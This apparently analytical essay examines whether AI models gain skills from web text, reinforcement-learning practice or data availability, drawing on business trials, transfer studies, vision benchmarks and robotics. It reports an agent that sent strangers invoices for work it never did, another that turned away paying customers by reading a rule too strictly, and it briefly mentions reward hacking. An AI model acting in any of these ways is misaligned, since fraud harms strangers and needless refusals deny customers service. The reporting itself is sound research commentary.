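Running a business is a harder test of long work because it has no fixed sequence of steps and the right plan may change every day. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the company Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, which opened on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, and could take payments and assign tasks to other agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

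| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable was the only model to sell steadily, mostly energy reports for building permits and printed programs for funerals, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. The funeral business made two sales and lost $503.

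The models could produce a website, an advertisement and something to sell, which they could have learned from finished examples. They did worse at deciding how much to spend and when to change plans, as we would expect if web text shows the results of long work but leaves out the process.

The trial is weak evidence for it, though, because nobody gave people the same task. Many human businesses would also lose money in their first three days. About 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same advertising and average sale, Fable would have had about $1,640 in revenue and lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. So even Fable's losses may be due to unattractive offers or unknown brands as much as to poor planning.

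An earlier trial had cruder failures. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, one of the models, for sending too many messages, it noticed that its plan had failed but switched to a worse one, sending strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

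Agents sometimes fail at work lasting days or weeks simply because they lose access to the record of what they have already done. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that the agent's past orders had dropped out of its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

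A café manager who couldn't remember last week's orders would make the same mistakes, however many accounts of running a café they had read. Better records of process in the training data wouldn't fix this, but a better harness might. A harness that kept GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning raised its score in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

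## Does training on purpose-made tasks save the argument?

If models learned to do long work by practicing in post-training, "trained on web text" no longer describes them. Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. A deflationary argument that depends only on what the web contains is therefore out of date, but its defenders can revise it by counting the practice tasks as part of the training distribution.

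### Attempt, check, reinforce

The training repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on a piece of code. It gives a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

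Nobody has to write a model solution. In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt has an advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the task. When a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

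### Tasks made to order

A *training environment* is a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic way to grade them. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for Surge AI, a company that sells such material. In 1,000 of them, an agent gets a real software project and a request for a change. Hidden tests check each requirement, and other tests check that the existing features still work. For example, an agent that passes 3 of 12 requirement tests gets a reward of 0.25, but an agent that breaks an existing feature gets nothing, even if it passes all 12.

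Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets are now growing strongly. The interviewees' main worries include *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to satisfy the checker without doing the task.

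Estimates of the spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That estimate covers only coding and computer-use tasks bought from outside suppliers, and Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments* (2025) reports that laboratories also build environments themselves. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains in capability were coming from more computation for reinforcement learning.

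### A skill arrives when someone pays for it

According to the revised deflationary argument, models pass exams because the web covers them, and they do other work once somebody pays to bring it into the training distribution. On this view, a rise in coding scores shows that developers invested in coding, but it shows little about any skill they haven't invested in.

ARC Prize gives a more precise version in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model (the model before post-training) contains enough knowledge of it and if answers in the field can be checked exactly. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so automation will spread first to fields where the investment pays. ARC Prize claims that human reasoning, by contrast, isn't bound by knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, since a brilliant chess player can't reason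 well about a tax dispute without learning some tax law. The difference may just be that people need to learn much less than models do.

ARC Prize's own games soon provided awkward evidence. Players can see exactly when they have completed a level, but knowledge of a field doesn't help them do it. GPT-6 Astra still mastered the hidden games within about six months of their release, though it may have practiced on similar ones.

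### What happens when every model gets the same practice?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how far practice explains the differences between models. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of a test during training, for example by including many multiple-choice questions, without using the test items themselves. The researchers regard this as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

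They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the GSM8K word problems. They then finetuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, a difference that could easily be chance.

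Leaked questions don't seem to explain the original lead. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily having more knowledge.

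This is strong evidence that practice can produce what looks like progress. But models trained with more computation still scored higher after everyone had practiced. Among the older models, computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. Equal practice removed the differences due to familiarity with the format, so practice on the test task couldn't explain the gap that remained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where training at high altitude gave runners an advantage but didn't make them all equally fast.

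### Does practice add abilities or bring them out?

Those models had no reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%, and that training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But if it gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, its average falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

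Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The original model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, so lucky guesses don't explain this result. The team concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't teach them new ways to reason. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems they could solve.

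The result is a problem for both sides. It suggests that the practice tasks developers paid for only made existing abilities reliable, so those abilities must have come from pretraining. But it also doesn't support the idea that models discover general methods through practice.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-14B solved before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. (BoxNet is a task from a puzzle collection called Reasoning Gym.)

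| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The fall on AIME 2024 and the rise on AIME 2025 each amount to two problems out of 30. The BoxNet result is more substantial and shows that the range of problems a model can solve doesn't always shrink. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These approaches may not be new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

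#### Combining known skills

A new skill may also be a combination of old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions but never showed them how to apply one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to do this, and they could use the skill in new settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models could do each part of a chained problem, and reinforcement learning still didn't help them with the whole chain unless earlier training had included some two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy.

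Qu offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination only if the model sometimes produces it by chance. In Qu's tests on three small models, some could reliably do every part but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving. Before reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues similarly gave models a few written solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained models solved an average of 9.8 percentage points more of the problems than the base models did, though some of the gain may have come from the model that wrote the solutions.

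The distinction between adding an ability and bringing it out also matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each step more reliable can amount to a new capability, because it lets a model finish long tasks it almost never finished before. Someone who needs such a task done would call that a new ability, even if the model learned no new kind of step.

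### Reasoning outside a very small world

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so the researchers knew exactly what was in distribution. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

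The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had practiced. When training included every combination except moving the first letter twice, they got the intermediate result for that combination right every time but the final answer only 0.01% of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

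The experiment shows that a model can write plausible steps without having learned the general procedure. It is weak evidence about models trained on the web, because two operations can form only four ordered pairs, and these models were trained on three of them. A model could fit those three pairs without learning a general rule for combining operations, just as a program could fit three sums without learning addition. The team found similar trends when it finetuned two larger pretrained models on the letter tasks, but this doesn't show how those models would do on ordinary problems.

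The models also learned the missing combination quickly when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the finetuning data. If the same holds for useful skills, a developer may need to pay for only a few examples of each. The revised argument would then be right about why models gain a skill, but it would give little reason to expect that to take long.

### Does practice in one field help in others?

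If models gain a skill only when someone makes training tasks for it, training in one field should do little for performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. This table shows some of the scores, in percent, before and after the training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5, 87.4 | 80.9, 82.9 |
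| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4, 35.3 | 30.5, 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4, 47.3 | 38.1, 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3, 66.1 | 69.3, 65.0 |
| ToolUse (use of software tools) | 30.9, 22.7 | 43.3, 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2, 59.6 | 69.3, 68.1 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gemma had already been through post-training and gained little in mathematics, so it had less improvement to carry over to other subjects. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its programming scores rose, and it scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, compared with 33.1% without them.

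Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained it on 5,000 prompts from different sources. In one version, a second model trained on human preferences scored Qwen's replies to everyday chat requests, without access to correct answers.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
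| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat with preference scores | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems raised the programming score by 24 points, and training on chat requests raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. These gains therefore didn't require an exact check of correctness, contrary to what ARC Prize's version would suggest. But since such different kinds of practice had nearly the same effect, they probably brought out abilities from pretraining. That makes the result weaker evidence that a model can carry a newly learned skill from one field to another.

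Mehta and colleagues provide some evidence of that on longer tasks. After training on Surge AI's 1,700 coding tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code, an open Chinese model, improved on all six outside benchmarks. One of them, SWE-Marathon, asks for complete software systems that take hours to build, unlike anything in the training set. The model completed 1 of its 20 tasks before the training and 5 after. In the runs Mehta and colleagues examined, the trained model checked its work against the request and kept track of what had to keep working. They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, from 20.5% to 26.3%. Surge AI benefits commercially from such findings, but habits like checking one's work could plausibly help in many fields.

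### How could the revised argument fail?

The revision makes it even easier to call a skill in distribution once a model has mastered it. If the web didn't cover the skill, a defender of the argument can say that developers bought practice tasks for it, or that it resembled other tasks they bought. Outsiders can't check either claim. Used this way, the argument fits every possible result, so it can't predict how a model will do.

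It becomes testable if its defenders commit themselves in advance to two predictions:

- Skills will arrive in order of how much data exists, how easily a computer can check the results, and how much developers spend.
- Training in one field will produce little improvement in fields that developers haven't paid for.

So far, the order in which models have mastered different fields mostly fits the argument. Mathematics and programming have plenty of text and answers that are easy to check exactly, and developers made practice tasks for them first. Models mastered both before office work, and METR found that models still lag on research tasks that require judgment. But because mathematics and programming have both advantages, early success in them doesn't show whether text or easy checking matters more. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on each field.

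Developers may also spend more on fields where their models already have some ability. A model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt, so developers have good reason to buy tasks that their models can already sometimes do. The order in which models gained skills would then match the order of spending, even if general improvements first made the models able to do some tasks in each field.

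The second prediction is a better test, and in its strict form it is wrong. Practice in mathematics improved programming, and agents solved nearly every problem in programming languages that developers have little commercial reason to train on. A weaker form fits the evidence better, in which practice at one skill improves others unevenly and sometimes makes a model worse at something else. Training on the skill itself still works best where the difference between the two kinds of training is large enough to matter. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics practice raised the conversation score less than half as much as chat practice did.

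## Which human skills lie outside text, and do they lag?

If models learn the skills their training material covers, they should learn the skills people seldom write about last. GPT-4's bar exam result in March 2023 is a convenient cutoff for testing this. A skill is *early* here if machines roughly matched people at it by then, and *late* otherwise.

### Seeing what a child sees

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 picture questions modeled on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. They left out pictures that contain a lot of text or depend on cultural knowledge. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins, and the solver has to match each item to its bin. Sixteen adults took the whole test. The table shows accuracy in percent.

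| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Finding the odd one out | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 22 kinds of task | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Chen and colleagues think that models turn a picture into a verbal description and reason from that, which loses exact shapes and positions. In the bin puzzle, Gemini described the cup's line as running down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but it had switched to another line at a crossing. The models did comparatively well on logical patterns, where the rule is easy to put into words.

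The team's own results don't support its statement that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. In a pilot with 20 questions and 20 children of each age, all from one school, Gemini beat the average three-year-old but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points, or four questions. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

Those results date from January 2026. In July, Kimi, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, published a comparison in which Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%, close to the adults' 94.1%. Claude Opus had improved from 14.2% with version 4.5 to 81.2% with version 4.8.

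The newer models could use Python, though, and the earlier ones couldn't. With code, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or trace a line through a crossing. On ZeroBench, a set of 100 very hard visual questions, Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, counting a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. On MMMU-Pro, which depends more on subject knowledge, Python added only about five points. So Python probably accounts for a good part of the rise on BabyVision. The models used it to turn visual problems, which they handle badly, into coding problems, much as the coding agents wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck.

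Practice may account for some of the rest, because the BabyVision questions have been public since January. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic perception, no model in the comparison scored above 60%. Kimi gives no human scores for that test or for ZeroBench. ZeroBench's questions were selected because the models of early 2025 failed them, and all of those models scored zero on a first attempt. Low scores on ZeroBench therefore don't show how far models lag behind people.

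### Why couldn't models tell the time?

The web is full of explanations of how to read a clock, so testing this skill can help show whether models fail for lack of text or lack of pictures. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench, a test from September 2025 with 180 specially drawn clocks. Five people averaged 89.1%, and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%. Most of the models could presumably have explained what the hands mean.

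*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, did so for 73% of real clocks and 51% of computer-drawn ones, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20% of the real ones. Watch advertisements conventionally show 10:10 because the hands then frame the maker's name. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, likewise suspect that the training data contains too few clocks showing other times.

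This counts against the deflationary argument about text, because plenty of text about clocks didn't help. It does look like the same argument applied to pictures, with models repeating what is common in their data. It also shows that a lag can have a cause as trivial as missing training data. A programmer could generate a million correctly labeled clock faces in an afternoon, so developers who cared about clocks could have trained on them long ago.

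Newer models still differ widely in what they can see. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way each of 61 symbols on an eye chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. Every developer has access to much the same web text, so text can't explain a range of 54 points. Poor vision doesn't explain all the errors either, because Grok reached 96.6% when it reasoned first, and Claude's accuracy through its API was 98.6% with a full prompt but 50.1% with a shorter one.

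### The same test in words and in pictures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three tests that psychologists use to study basic mental abilities, and gave them to ten models in both text and pictures:

- In Raven's matrices, the solver completes a three-by-three grid of patterns.
- In a memory test, the solver opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the solver finds it, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet.
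- In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the solver matches cards by color, shape or number without being told which. After several correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning.

The memory test has the clearest comparison. Its score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of moves that were not avoidable mistakes. Someone who finds six of eight tokens and makes one avoidable mistake in ten moves scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a description in words that added no new information.

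People averaged 0.90 without a record of their earlier moves and 0.98 with one, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record. When they failed, they had either misread the picture or misused information they had, for example by reopening a box they had already found empty.

On Raven's matrices, people solved 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of those written as strings of characters, while GPT-5 solved 54–61% of the written ones. The two sets contain different puzzles, so the lower human score on the written set doesn't prove that text is harder for people. The models did best at card sorting, where several scored in the human range. The weaker models often found the right rule but then failed to keep following it.

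At most 11 people took each of the new tests, and the models date from 2025. Still, the results suggest that those models could reason about these tasks well enough when someone described the scene in words. Scores on the picture matrices barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. If the deflationary argument is right, a skill outside text should show this pattern, but ten models are too few to establish that the correlation is near zero.

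### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Handling objects is even further from text. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The company tested the robot in homes that weren't in the model's training data, where it put dishes in a sink, tidied clothes and made a bed. It could clean up a whole kitchen or bedroom over several minutes, but it made mistakes that no adult would make, such as getting stuck on an unfamiliar drawer handle.

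The model had learned from about 400 hours of household work by similar robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. For comparison, reading Olmo 3's pretraining text at a normal pace would take a person nearly 300 million hours. Nobody can collect hand movements from the web the way they collect sentences, because people don't record how hard they grip a cup.

A fixed job in a factory is much easier. In November 2025, the humanoid robot company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. The robots repeated one task in one place, so this is weak evidence of how they would cope in an unfamiliar factory. Both reports come from companies that sell or develop the robots. They show that household work came late, but both are more than a year old, so they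 don't show how large the gap is now.

### Moravec's paradox

Robotics researchers noticed this ordering long before anyone trained a model on the web. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as *Moravec's paradox*.

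Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and those who did it badly tended to die young. Selection therefore refined these skills so highly that we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. It feels difficult because we are new to it and not very good at it, so a machine has less to catch up with.

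On this account, robots lag because handling objects is harder than law, whatever the web contains. The missing-text explanation also predicts that robots will lag, so we need a different case to tell the two apart, an ancient skill with plenty of training data. Recognizing objects is such a skill, because people have labeled millions of photographs. In 2015, a Microsoft network named the objects in ImageNet photographs with an error rate of 3.6%, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Human vision has been evolving for far longer than the skills used in law, but machines matched people at this part of vision about eight years before GPT-4 passed the bar exam.

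That suggests a lack of data explains the lag better than evolutionary age does, though not better than difficulty in general. Labeling photographs is a small part of seeing, and ten years later models with access to billions of pictures still lost track of a line where it crossed another. The explanations from data and evolution are also compatible, since evolution may have prepared people so well for moving and seeing that a child needs few examples, while a machine has to learn the equivalent from data that nobody has recorded.

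### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs, the heart and some blotches, and can't follow the experts' comments. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, then scars and signs of disease. A textbook's words only make sense once the student has learned to see what they refer to.

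Machines could learn this tacit skill without waiting for anyone to put it into words. An expert who can't explain a diagnosis can still make one, and each picture with its diagnosis is a training example. In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 128,000 photographs of retinas that eye doctors had graded. Without textbooks, it learned to detect eye disease caused by diabetes about as accurately as the doctors did.

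A midwife who feels a pregnant woman's abdomen to tell which way the baby is lying also uses a tacit skill, but the hospital records only the conclusion. It doesn't record what the midwife felt, which a machine would need as input. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly when work leaves no record of what the expert perceived and did.

#### Learning on the job

New employees gain much of their tacit knowledge in their first weeks, when they learn which customers complain and what a machine sounds like before it jams. A deployed language model's weights normally don't change while it works, so from one week to the next it retains only what the harness saves, usually as text.

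Kimi K3 can process a million tokens of text at once, which a person would need about 50 hours to read. Condensing older material did not lower its score on a test of web research, where it got 91.2% with the condensed record and 90.4% with the full one. But Kimi warns that the model's work can become highly unstable if the harness fails to return all its earlier reasoning, or if K3 continues a session that another model started.

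Notes can hold facts and procedures but are less suited to skills. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. A developer can instead train the lessons into the model's weights, but that requires many examples and can damage the model's other abilities.

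None of the tests described so far measured how much an agent improves over a month in the same job compared with a new employee. The claim that models lag at this kind of improvement therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. The argument is strongest for the kind of knowledge Polanyi described, because a memory made of text can store only what someone can put into words.

### Cases that break the rule

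Several skills came early without much help from web text. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. It had started from records of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat the earlier program 100 games to 0. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It had learned from some 170,000 known structures. (People can't do this by looking at a protein's sequence, so it isn't really a human skill.)

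Image generators became widely available in 2022, and that August a picture made with one won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. These generators were trained on a huge number of pictures, with web text used only as captions. Driving is a borderline case. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, after more than a decade of work, whereas a person can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Waymo's researchers later reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but the comparison covers only the few cities where the cars operate.

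Other skills came late even though the web covers them well, including contest programming and mathematics, where GPT-4 did badly. Humor also seems to have lagged. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were variations on the same 25 jokes. This shows a lack of variety, but variety is only part of being funny, and newer models may do better.

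The most informative experiment on fiction is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), who had writers in training and AI models imitate well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI passages when a model had been finetuned on an author's complete books. A shortage of text can't explain the prompted models' failure, because the web and digital libraries already held a great deal of fiction. Passages of a few hundred words don't test whether a model can keep a whole novel coherent. Writing a novel also involves drafts and discarded plots that don't appear in the published book.

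| | Early (by March 2023) | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Well recorded in text | Bar exam and many other professional exams | Contest mathematics and programming; clock reading, as far as instructions go; probably humor and fiction |
| Poorly recorded in text | Go without human games; protein structure; naming objects in photographs; grading retinal photographs; image generation; driving in a few cities | Mazes, tangled lines and hidden blocks; ARC puzzles; housework by robots; probably learning on the job |

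### What predicts the order better?

If text coverage decided the order, the top right and bottom left cells would be nearly empty. Neither is, but the count isn't fair because most of their entries were chosen for looking like exceptions. The bottom left cell also contains specialized systems, such as a program trained on images of retinas. A defender of the deflationary argument could reply that it concerns language models, not programs that were never expected to learn from text. Text coverage predicts the order better for language models alone. They passed exams while they still failed at simple pictures, and they did better on the memory test when someone described the boxes in words.

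The availability of data of any kind predicts how early models learn a skill better than the availability of text does. Every early entry in the bottom row had either a large collection of examples or, as with Go, a way to generate them. Robots had neither at a comparable scale. This also explains the clocks, since there were many pictures of clocks but few with varied times. It doesn't explain fiction or contest mathematics, where models did badly for a while even though examples existed.

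Ease of checking helps explain some of those cases. Contest mathematics improved quickly once developers could reward correct answers, and nobody has an automatic check for a good joke or a good novel. But it doesn't explain why clock reading came late, since that is very easy to check, or why image generation came early, since no program can decide whether a picture is beautiful.

Spending is the hardest factor to judge. Developers had little reason to care about clocks or children's puzzles until someone published embarrassing scores on them. BabyVision appeared in January 2026, and by July a developer was listing it beside the standard benchmarks in a product launch. That fits the idea that models lagged on these tasks more because developers neglected them than because text didn't cover them. But companies spent billions on self-driving cars and still needed more than ten years, so money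 doesn't quickly replace data that has to come from the physical world.

The order may also become less informative, because if developers train models on hundreds of fields at once, few skills will depend only on what is on the web. Kimi says its October 2026 model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more post-training, including joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", and that it improved in all of them.

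Household robots are the best remaining test of whether the supply of training data predicts the order in which AI acquires skills. If they become competent only after companies have collected or simulated millions of hours of handling objects, it will have predicted that order well. The general-competence view will have gained its strongest support outside text if a robot can learn to clean an unfamiliar kitchen from a few hundred hours of practice because its underlying model was trained on so much other text and video.
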